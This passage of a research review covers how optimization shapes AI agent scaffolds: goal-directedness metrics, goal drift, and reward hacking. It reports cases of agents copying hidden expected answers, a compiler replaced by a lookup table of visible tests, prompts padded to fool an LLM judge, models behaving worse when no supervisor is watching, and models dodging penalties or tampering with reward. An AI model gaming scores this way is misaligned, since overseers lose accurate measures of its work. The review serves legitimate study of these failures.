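A coin flip scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always walks toward the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

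This measure addresses the problem raised by Shah's twitching robot. If the utility function can depend on the robot's own actions, any fixed behaviour gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as the states the robot brings about. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative, for the same reason. For a coding agent, better targets would be the finished function and the cost of the run.

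MEG is lower for easy goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, the optimal policy's MEG fell, because many policies reach a large target by chance. When they had the algorithm search for the goal instead of specifying it, MEG stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the one it had optimized.

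The experiments included no language models. In principle, one could apply the method to a scaffold by treating every call to the planner, coder and checker as a decision and testing whether one utility function predicts all of them. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so comparing a scaffold that makes three calls with one that makes ten would require correcting for that. The method also requires running other policies in the same environment, and doing this for every text a module could write would take far too much computation.

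*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) tests whether a policy looks more like the product of optimizing some reward than like a policy drawn at random, so the test doesn't start from one guessed goal. Rewards that depend on only a few states count as stronger signs of a goal. For language models, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its fine-tuning had used feedback on a few tokens or on all of them. The classifier was often right, but neither kind of training guarantees that a model has a goal.

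### Using the capabilities a system has

Everitt and colleagues turn their definition of goal-directedness, which concerns how fully a model uses its capabilities, into a formula. If R is the model's result on a task, the measure is

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]),

where R₀ is the result of acting at random and R* is the best result possible with the model's capabilities. Suppose a task is to build a tall tower. Random building gives 15 cm, full use of the model's capabilities would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. Then GD is 2/3.

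R* is hard to find. Everitt and colleagues used Blocksworld, a simulated world of three to five blocks, where they could test each capability separately. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement of it has a random error of about 10%. The model can measure a block any number of times. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To predict R* for this task, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that chose blocks using height estimates with errors of that size.

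Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third also required the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action went wrong and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupted the model. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurements.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness (a GD of 1), especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

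A model could score high on either goal-directedness or success without scoring high on the other. No model performed the building task perfectly, but two did about as well as their separate capabilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower it had been told to build, but did no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something more general than skill at one of them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little.

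The models tested had no scaffold and were older than today's. But the method suits composite systems, because a scaffold divides the work into parts that a researcher can test separately. The method also shows how an optimizer could raise a score while lowering goal-directedness. Suppose a better measuring tool raises the tower height the system could achieve from 18 to 20 cm, but its actual towers grow only from 17 to 17.5 cm. GD then falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the towers are taller.

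### Distraction in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a map of a grid world and moved one square at a time toward a goal. This setup is close to a bare model, since the surrounding code only provides the map and carries out the moves.

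Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, as expected of an agent that steers by its goal. The model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys mean progress, and this association competed with the instruction in the prompt.

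They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructions had about 70% of squares correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent lapses in goal pursuit may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. The evidence is correlational, because changing the activity in a single layer didn't reliably change the model's moves.

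The same distinction applies to a scaffold, which stores some of its information about the world in saved notes. If the checker reads an out-of-date note and undoes the coder's work, the two modules may have the same goal and differ only in their information. An optimizer could fix that by repairing the memory, without changing either module's priorities.

### Goal drift in simulated stock trading

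*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long run. The agent managed a simulated investment fund, with tools for checking the fund and trading stocks. Its prompt gave it one goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news articles that encouraged a competing goal, such as profit, without directly instructing it to switch.

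The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent puts into stocks that suit its assigned goal without the pressure, minus the share it puts into them with the pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Arike and colleagues then added sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one. Drift fell significantly for every model and both goals.

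That prompt wasn't enough to prevent drift in a harder version of the test. The agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 trading quarters as a step toward reducing emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 simulations, but after the longest profit phase, with added pressure, it often failed to sell the wrong stocks it already held. All the models were worse at selling old holdings than at buying the right new ones.

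The agents seem to have drifted partly because they copied their own past behaviour. They mostly drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When the researchers kept the agents' stocks but erased the history, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. A scaffold's memory rules could therefore affect how well an agent keeps to its goal. A rule that replaces old trades with a short summary might help the agent switch back, but a rule that left out the original goal would make switching back harder.

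These agents were composite systems that used the same model and tools under both prompts, so the experiment is the closest of these studies to a before-and-after comparison of a scaffold. But people wrote the stronger prompt specifically to prevent drift. An optimizer that scored agents only on profits or emissions might find such a prompt, or it might find a better rule for picking stocks and leave the agent just as easy to distract.

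### Goals in the eye of the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because every measure starts from someone's model of the agent, its options and its goal, and the score only measures how well that model fits.

One problem is how finely to describe the goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin, and many matches look the same either way. Another is that some goals make all behaviour equally good. If a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it walks, we can't infer from its walking whether it wanted to go there.

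The objection about multiple agents is the most relevant to scaffolds. MEG models a single decision maker in an environment that makes no decisions. When two mice chase the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can also describe a planner and a checker as one agent with two parts or as two agents, and this choice can change the result.

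MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this. They treat goals as useful descriptions and say that MEG measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides. A measure that depends on the observer can still be used to compare two systems, as long as the observer fixes the description in advance and applies it to both. If one goal predicts an optimized system's decisions much better than the original's, the two systems really do behave differently, whatever one thinks goals are.

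### An experiment before and after optimization

None of these studies measures the same composite system before and after an optimizer changes its scaffold. This experiment could be done with existing tools.

A test of whether optimizing a scaffold produces coherent goal pursuit would use one frozen model with at least three kinds of scaffold: the original, versions that an optimizer selected by their end-to-end scores, and versions with a similar number of edits chosen without looking at the scores. The last group is needed because a language model may write more consistent prompts whenever it edits them. Only a difference between the two edited groups would be evidence that selection pressure had an effect. Several independent searches would be better than one, since a single search may happen to find an unusual scaffold.

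The tasks should be of a kind that the optimizer never used, with trade-offs that the modules can settle differently. In the running example, the researchers could save the state of a run and restore it for each module. The planner would choose between the short and the fast version of a function, the coder between the fast and the guarded version, and the checker between the guarded and the short version. Two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles, so modules that chose at random would form a cycle 25% of the time, which gives a baseline.

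Each module should make each choice many times, to distinguish conflicting priorities from the random variation that error-incoherence measures. If the checker picks the guarded version in 11 of 20 runs, a cycle may be noise. If it picks that version in 19 of 20 runs and the other two modules choose as consistently, the conflict is stable.

The systems also need similar success rates for a fair comparison. An optimized system that finishes sooner has fewer chances to contradict itself, and one that fails less often can have higher error-incoherence for that reason alone. The researchers could give the original system enough time to succeed as often as the optimized one, then count conflicts per decision instead of per run.

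Researchers should count conflicts between modules both in the running system and in the choices each module makes separately. A rule that stops the loop after two rounds would lower only the first count. If the modules' separate choices also fit one ranking on unfamiliar tasks, the optimizer has produced something closer to shared priorities. Changing the price of tests partway through would show whether the modules adjust together or keep following a fixed rule.

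The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If optimization halved the rate of conflicts from 20% to 10%, about 200 decisions per group, each on a different task, would detect it 80% of the time:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² = 196.

Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 tasks per group.

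## Experiments on score exploitation by optimized scaffolds

Making a coding agent better at its tasks also raises its score, so success alone doesn't show whether optimization has shaped the agent toward the task or toward the score. The difference becomes visible when the score can be raised without doing the task any better. Raising it this way is called score exploitation, or reward hacking.

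An exploit can be a fixed part of the scaffold. For example, an optimizer could paste the expected answers to the February tests into the coder's prompt, which would help only on those tests. A system could also look for exploits in situations the optimizer never used, for instance by searching each new project for a file of expected answers. Only a system that does this is pursuing its score, rather than just having been selected for a high one.

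Language models have been known since at least 2024 to exploit a score without any change to their weights. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studied models that see the effects of their earlier outputs. For example, an agent that tries to increase engagement on social media might reread its old posts and make the new ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The paper's definition of reward hacking includes side effects such as this toxicity, while the definition in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) does not. In that study, one model wrote essays, and the same model with a different prompt scored them and gave feedback. The exploitation was that the model's scores drifted away from those of human readers. Scaffold optimizers also save the changes they make, so an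 exploit found on one input can affect every later one.

### Exploits in prompts, code and files

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimizers on contract review and code assessment. One agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and a language model judged whether its explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects didn't change. The exploit is a fixed instruction that a developer could remove by deleting a few lines.

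Other agents found an exploit while working. They had access to a folder of saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers from it. They passed all 47 cases of a contract test, compared with 68.1% in a clean workspace without tools. One case had an absurd expected answer that flagged an ordinary full stop as a violation, so passing it showed that the agents had copied. This is closer to seeking out exploits, but Wahi doesn't compare these agents with unoptimized ones, so the model may have done it even without being optimized.

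Errors in the scoring data can also lead a system away from its task. In one case, the data wrongly labelled a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant, so the agent lost points for correctly reporting the omission. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. These are field reports from small test sets, most with fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run.

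Code search can write exploits into the rest of the scaffold. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search that raised the score on 30 security repairs from the original scaffold's 46.7 to a perfect score. Some scaffolds had built-in assumptions about those tasks. One treated every task as the same kind of memory error in the same text-decoding code. Such a scaffold can spread through an evolutionary search, like the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that defeated a check. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate agent inspect each candidate's code and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

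### An agent rewritten for a hidden score

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence in the other direction. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model. The agent edits the code until it has spent a fixed budget, then returns one version. While it works, it sees only a public score. The version it returns gets a private score, calculated on data that the agent never sees.

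The outer loop rewrites the research agent itself. Another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a change to the best one. The grade of an agent a is its average private score over T tasks,

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r_priv(x̂_t),

where x̂_t is the solution it returns for task t. The rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its grade is higher. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites, and every version of the research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so only the scaffold changed. The tasks covered machine learning, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and improving other agents' scaffolds.

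One run lasted eight days and produced 100 agents, including the original. The outer loop accepted seven rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two more runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on benchmarks not used in the selection. To measure exploitation, they used GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a real training program. They counted an exploit if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but, when used in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup. For example, a kernel that runs twice as fast in isolation but slows down training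 would count.

| Agent | Algorithm contests | Machine learning contests (percentile) | Weather forecasting (skill gain) | Research code (% improvement) | Kernel exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0 | 55% |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7 | 39% |
| After step 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9 | 32% |
| Built by people | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6 | 39% |

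The exploitation rates cover 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, which means about 21 exploits for the original agent, 12 for the final one and 15 for the human-built one. If the combinations were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about two standard errors. The difference of three between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be due to chance. The rates also come from a single line of descent, and the other two runs might have produced a different trend.

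Srikanth and colleagues say the loop never explicitly optimized for the reduction, but the grade did select against something very similar. A solution that raises the public score without working on new data gets a poor private score, so an agent that returned many such solutions would have had trouble becoming the best agent.

### What the rewrites changed

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, such as "aggressive rewrite" and "robust simple", and every five steps it tries a different style on the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history, which makes its prompts up to about 50 times shorter.

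Some of the changes look like safeguards. Every prompt for writing code now contains a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust, general approaches. A separate rule penalizes solutions whose scores stand out from the other top scores, because those scores may be due to luck. When the researchers replayed this rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

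The final agent's code also includes a patch to an evaluation script. On one task, the script for the private score crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the patch prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system repaired the evaluation rather than exploiting it. But a crash that wipes out all the test results can only hurt an agent's grade, so an optimizer that selects only for the grade would keep the same patch. The patch shows that the agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran, so a harmful change might have been possible too.

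The researchers also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in charge of three others. All six runs started from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs led by the improved agent reached their final range after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the others, but three runs each are too few to tell whether it is faster. The results give no evidence that self-improvement was accelerating.

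### Programs that pass the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured what happens when a search selects on visible tests instead. Each of their 30 tasks asks for a whole program, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine features in ways that the specification already requires. The measure of exploitation is

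Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. With Claude Code, the average gap was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

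In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler. One search first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognized each visible test program and returned its stored output. The search selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This search used AIDE, and the original agent in AIDE² descends from that method.

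Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't read the columns that the code for joining tables had created. Zhao and colleagues say such coordination failures aren't deliberate exploitation, though their measure includes them. One would expect these failures when the score is based on how well the parts work separately.

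Adding visible tests that combine features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points.

### Training on a reward with a hidden counterpart

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied the same split between a visible and a hidden score in small grid worlds. The agent sees the observed reward, while the hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a forbidden square, and the observed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

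Models with no training on these worlds already exploited them. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39. The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of these failures may have been misunderstandings. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the best possible score of about 50.

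Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both rewards and showed no comparable gap. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25 in Absent Supervisor. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0.

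During this GRPO training, the models found the short path or the single arrow almost immediately. The safe path in Absent Supervisor and full laps in Boat Race never appeared in the runs, so GRPO had nothing better to reinforce. The models still took the short path under a version that credited each step separately, because no way of assigning credit can reward a path the models never tried. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome.

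These were language models with almost no scaffold, and the training changed their weights, so the experiment doesn't measure scaffold optimization. It does show that a system can have a low rate of exploitation for reasons unrelated to what it is aiming at. In a world designed to test whether agents accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden reward because it mistook the square that could shut it down for an object to collect.

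### How close the exploit is

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks whether exploitation differs when an optimizer changes weights, selects among outputs or edits prompts. Training can make an almost impossible behaviour common, and the result is hard to inspect. Selection can return only what the model already produces, but it can make a rare output the usual one. Prompts are easy to read, though a short edit can have large and unexpected effects. In a scaffold, these methods can build on each other, as when a prompt makes an exploit more common, selection picks it out, and training on the selected outputs moves it into the weights.

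The comparison is theoretical and uses a small worked example instead of experiments on language models. In the example, a model can produce five outputs, and an optimizer uses either score A or score B as a proxy for their true quality.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
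| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates d and e, which are rare. Score B overrates a, which the model produces half of the time. Without any selection, the average true quality is 0.31. Suppose the system now samples four outputs and returns the one with the highest score. With score A, the average quality doubles to 0.62. With score B, the chance of returning a is

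1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94,

and the average quality falls to 0.05.

Selecting from more samples eventually lowers quality under score A as well. Average quality peaks at 0.68 with eight samples but falls to 0.29 with a hundred, because a hundred samples nearly always include d or e. A stand-in for prompt editing, which could shift the probabilities only by a limited amount, ended at 0.60 with score A and 0.04 with score B. Limits on optimization therefore protect against distant exploits but do little about nearby ones. Wahi concludes that none of the three methods is always the safest.

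The grid worlds resemble score B, since stepping back and forth over an arrow is one of the first things a model tries. The lookup-table compiler is closer to score A, since the search produced a genuine compiler first and took longer to find something that scored higher.

### Hidden scores and varied tasks

Many exploits gain nothing when a hidden score determines which agents are kept. In the AIDE² runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the best agent on the public score. Selecting on the public score would have favored them. Some were probably lucky or had overfitted by accident, but selecting on the hidden score excluded them all.

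Agents can sometimes exploit a score even when the answers are hidden, because each score reveals some information about them. With unlimited submissions, an agent can, in principle, work out the answers by changing one at a time and checking whether the score changes. Anthropic removed all the labels from its automated research agents' workspace and scored their predictions on a remote server, but the agents still found exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits.

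AIDE² hides the private score from the research agent but shows it to the outer loop as a grade after every rewrite that runs. Over 99 proposals, the outer loop could slowly fit the private data, though the gains on outside benchmarks suggest that this wasn't the main source of improvement. *Evo-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem in its final test by freezing the chosen scaffold first and returning no results to the model that wrote it.

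Varied tasks also reduce the value of a narrow exploit. Suppose one rewrite raises the score on a single task by 0.5 through an exploit, and another raises every score by 0.05 through better work. With five tasks, the exploit raises the average by 0.5/5 = 0.1, more than the better work does, but with twenty it raises the average by only 0.025. Adding tasks helps only if the exploit doesn't work on them. The preamble that raised the scores from the contract judge would work on any task with the same judge, so adding more contracts wouldn't have reduced its value.

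### Better safeguards or a more general aim

Exploitation fell in AIDE² on a kind of task that the optimizer had never used, so the cause can't be a fix for one particular exploit and must be some behavior that carries over to new tasks. That behavior could have come from a single sentence, the reminder about hidden data, which goes into every prompt for writing code. The reminder is good advice on the kernel tasks too. Zeng and colleagues found that one rule often accounts for most of an optimized prompt's gains, and the same may be true here. The new search method could also have contributed, because an agent that spreads its effort over several styles is less likely to use its whole budget refining one exploit. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test the changes separately.

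Changing the scaffold usually has a smaller effect than in AIDE², where exploitation fell by 23 points. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, moved two models from their makers' scaffolds to a shared one. Averaged over matched settings, exploitation rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the tasks and the definition of an exploit were different from those in AIDE², and nobody had selected the BAITBENCH scaffolds for their results on hidden data.

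A system can have both safeguards and a general aim. If a written reminder leads a capable model to check whether each new kernel would work in practice, the composite system is steering toward usable kernels in an unfamiliar situation. That meets a modest standard of goal-directedness, even though the goal is a sentence in a prompt and the model's weights haven't changed.

Research on trained weights shows that the opposite tendency, to exploit the score, can also generalize. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that models trained on easy exploits became more likely to find new ones, and that some went on to tamper with their own reward. Exploitation was rewarded during training in those experiments, but mostly wasn't rewarded in AIDE². Both results fit the view that optimization can give a system a general tendency that depends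 on what the score rewards.

It remains unclear whether the agents in AIDE² are aiming at good work or at a good hidden score, because the two nearly always coincided. Researchers could add only the reminder to the original agent, and remove only the reminder from the final one, to measure how much of the fall that sentence caused. They could also plant a flaw that raises both the public and private scores while making the solution worse, and describe it to the agent. The agent should use the flaw if it aims at the hidden score, but not if it aims at good work.

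## Deployed systems: how much of the loop is optimized

Researchers built most of the systems described so far in order to test an optimizer. Companies that build agents for everyday work rarely use one. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems in production or pilot use. Sample sizes vary because not everyone answered every question.

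| Practice | Share | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People write the prompts without a model's help | 34% | 53 surveyed systems |
| People write the prompts with a model's help | 45% | 53 surveyed systems |
| A prompt optimizer writes the prompts | 9% | 53 surveyed systems |
| The team uses models without training their weights | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The agent takes fewer than 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
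| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
| The team has no benchmark for its agent | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 9% represents only about five systems, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%. The researchers distributed the survey partly through their own networks, and one of them, Lakshya Agrawal, also led the work on GEPA, a prompt optimizer. If anything, the sample therefore probably has more users of prompt optimizers than is typical. Of the 20 teams interviewed, one had explored automated prompt optimization and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning.

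Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a sequence of tasks that people set in advance. One of them prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The agent does each step by itself but can't change the order or the objectives.

Most of these teams would struggle to use an end-to-end optimizer because they have no score that a program can calculate hundreds of times. The insurance team, for example, learns about some mistakes only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money.

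LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of more than 1,300 professionals from late 2025, has similar results. About 89% of respondents had tools for recording what their agents do, but only 52% ran evaluations, and few respondents fine-tuned models. Ren and colleagues write that self-improving agents are now moving from prototypes to deployed systems. Both surveys are about a year old, so this may be true of 2026.

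### Tuning the switches of an existing scaffold

In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) of JP Morgan automated part of the tuning of a production scaffold. The scaffold runs codex-py, a Python version of OpenAI's Codex agent, and has about 40 switches and thresholds, which allow more than a trillion combinations. They studied nine switches, each turning on an optional feature such as a cache of tool results, which leaves 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

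They first spent four rounds tuning the switches by hand, using GPT-5.4 Nano on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench-2.

| Features switched on | Tasks passed (of 89) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15 |
| Five (best result by hand) | 17 |
| The same five and a self-check | 13 |
| The same five and three published techniques | 12 |
| Two, chosen by HARBOR | 17 |

The self-check made the model review each answer before submitting it. With this small model, most revisions turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although another team had reported gains with a stronger model. One of the three published techniques replaced long tool outputs with summaries. The summaries also went into the cache, so later steps that needed exact lines from a file found only a summary. The other two had no effect because of bugs that the manual tuning missed. One saved lessons that later runs couldn't read, and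 the control code never called the other.

HARBOR, the automated method, uses a surrogate model to predict how well each combination of features will perform, as MIPRO does for prompts. It then tests the combinations with the most predicted improvement relative to the resources needed to test them, usually on a small subset of tasks, and skips any that it predicts will fall well below the starting scaffold. The team had to limit testing because its token quota allowed only about one full evaluation per weekday. The search started with the records of the manual rounds and used the equivalent of 3.5 full evaluations.

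HARBOR chose a memory feature and a feature that compresses the history. The memory never retrieved anything, so in effect only compression was on. Sengupta and Wang emphasize that this configuration solved five more tasks than the most elaborate manual version. But it solved only two more than the scaffold with every feature off, which is within their noise estimate of about three tasks in either direction. In full tests, five HARBOR proposals scored 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18. The features in the proposal that scored 19 never ran, so that was effectively another score for the starting scaffold.

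Sengupta and Wang argue that there is much more to gain, since at least one configuration passed each of 81 tasks. But that number is similar to pass@k and rises with every extra run. If every task had a 17% chance of passing on each run, ten runs would solve

1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 84%

of the tasks at least once, even if all the configurations were equally good.

HARBOR scores whole runs but can only turn features on or off. It can end the conflict between the summaries and the cache by switching one of them off, whereas a code search such as Meta-Harness could also rewrite them to work together. HARBOR also needs a new search whenever the model, the agent or the kind of task changes.

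### What the laboratories have disclosed

In a February 2026 post also called *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI's Ryan Lopopolo describes how a few engineers built an internal product of about a million lines of code without writing any themselves. When Codex failed, the engineers asked which tool, document or check it was missing, and had Codex add it. Agents reviewed most of the changes, and human review was optional.

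Codex tended to copy bad patterns that were already in the code, and at first the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Later, they wrote down their principles and scheduled agents to look for violations. Automatic checks also enforce rules about which parts of the code can depend on which. The agents' work is more consistent as a result of these rules, which people chose. Lopopolo doesn't describe any software that compares versions of the scaffold by score.

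OpenAI has disclosed less about training. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, who writes that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness" and that the harness is also shaped around the model. Chua lists several things the models learn this way, including tool use and shortening the history. OpenAI probably rewards the results of whole runs in this scaffold, but Chua doesn't describe the reward or explain who or what reshapes the harness. People probably make most of the decisions about the harness, since Bolin points readers to public discussions of them on GitHub, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) traces some of the rules for managing history to bugs that users reported.

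Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has published much more. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning inside the same scaffold that customers use. When the history gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote in the run, including the summaries, so training shapes the agent's memory as well as its actions, favouring summaries that preserve what later calls need.

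Besides rewarding the final result, Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for long runs and for to-do items that the model creates but leaves unfinished. The team also watched for unwanted habits, such as using only the terminal, and occasionally added a reward to correct one.

Cursor also trains on its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects user responses, turns them into rewards, updates the weights and checks the new model on benchmarks. The cycle can produce a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

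This training produced two exploits. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both by changing how it calculates rewards. In both cases, the model had learned to avoid bad scores on tasks it was likely to fail. This is more general than memorizing an answer, but it may still be a learned reflex.

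This is the closest that any of these companies has come to describing automated optimization of a whole product, but the automated part changes only the weights. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) reports that Cursor's staff spend weeks adapting the scaffold to each new model. They run benchmarks, use the agent themselves, and adjust prompts and tools where the model gets confused.

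### What keeps the parts separate

Many agents combine parts from different suppliers. Of the 22 surveyed systems for which Pan and colleagues have data, 59% use more than one model. Suppliers also train their models on different tools. Heule and Katz report that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string with another. Either company's models can use the other's format, but they make more mistakes and need more reasoning. If a customer switches models in the middle of a conversation, the history will be full of calls to tools that the new model may not have.

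This may be why models often do worse in other companies' scaffolds. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares SWE-bench Multilingual scores for four outside models, and all four scored 2.0 to 7.9 points lower in Cursor's scaffold than their makers reported. But a poor fit isn't the only possible reason. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes failing to reproduce GPT-5.3-Codex's reported score in three scaffolds, including OpenAI's own.

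Model upgrades can also leave a scaffold out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers made the scaffold clear the history and restart the model from a written handover. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, which made the restarts "dead weight". Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep running old models because a new one would break their prompts and tests.

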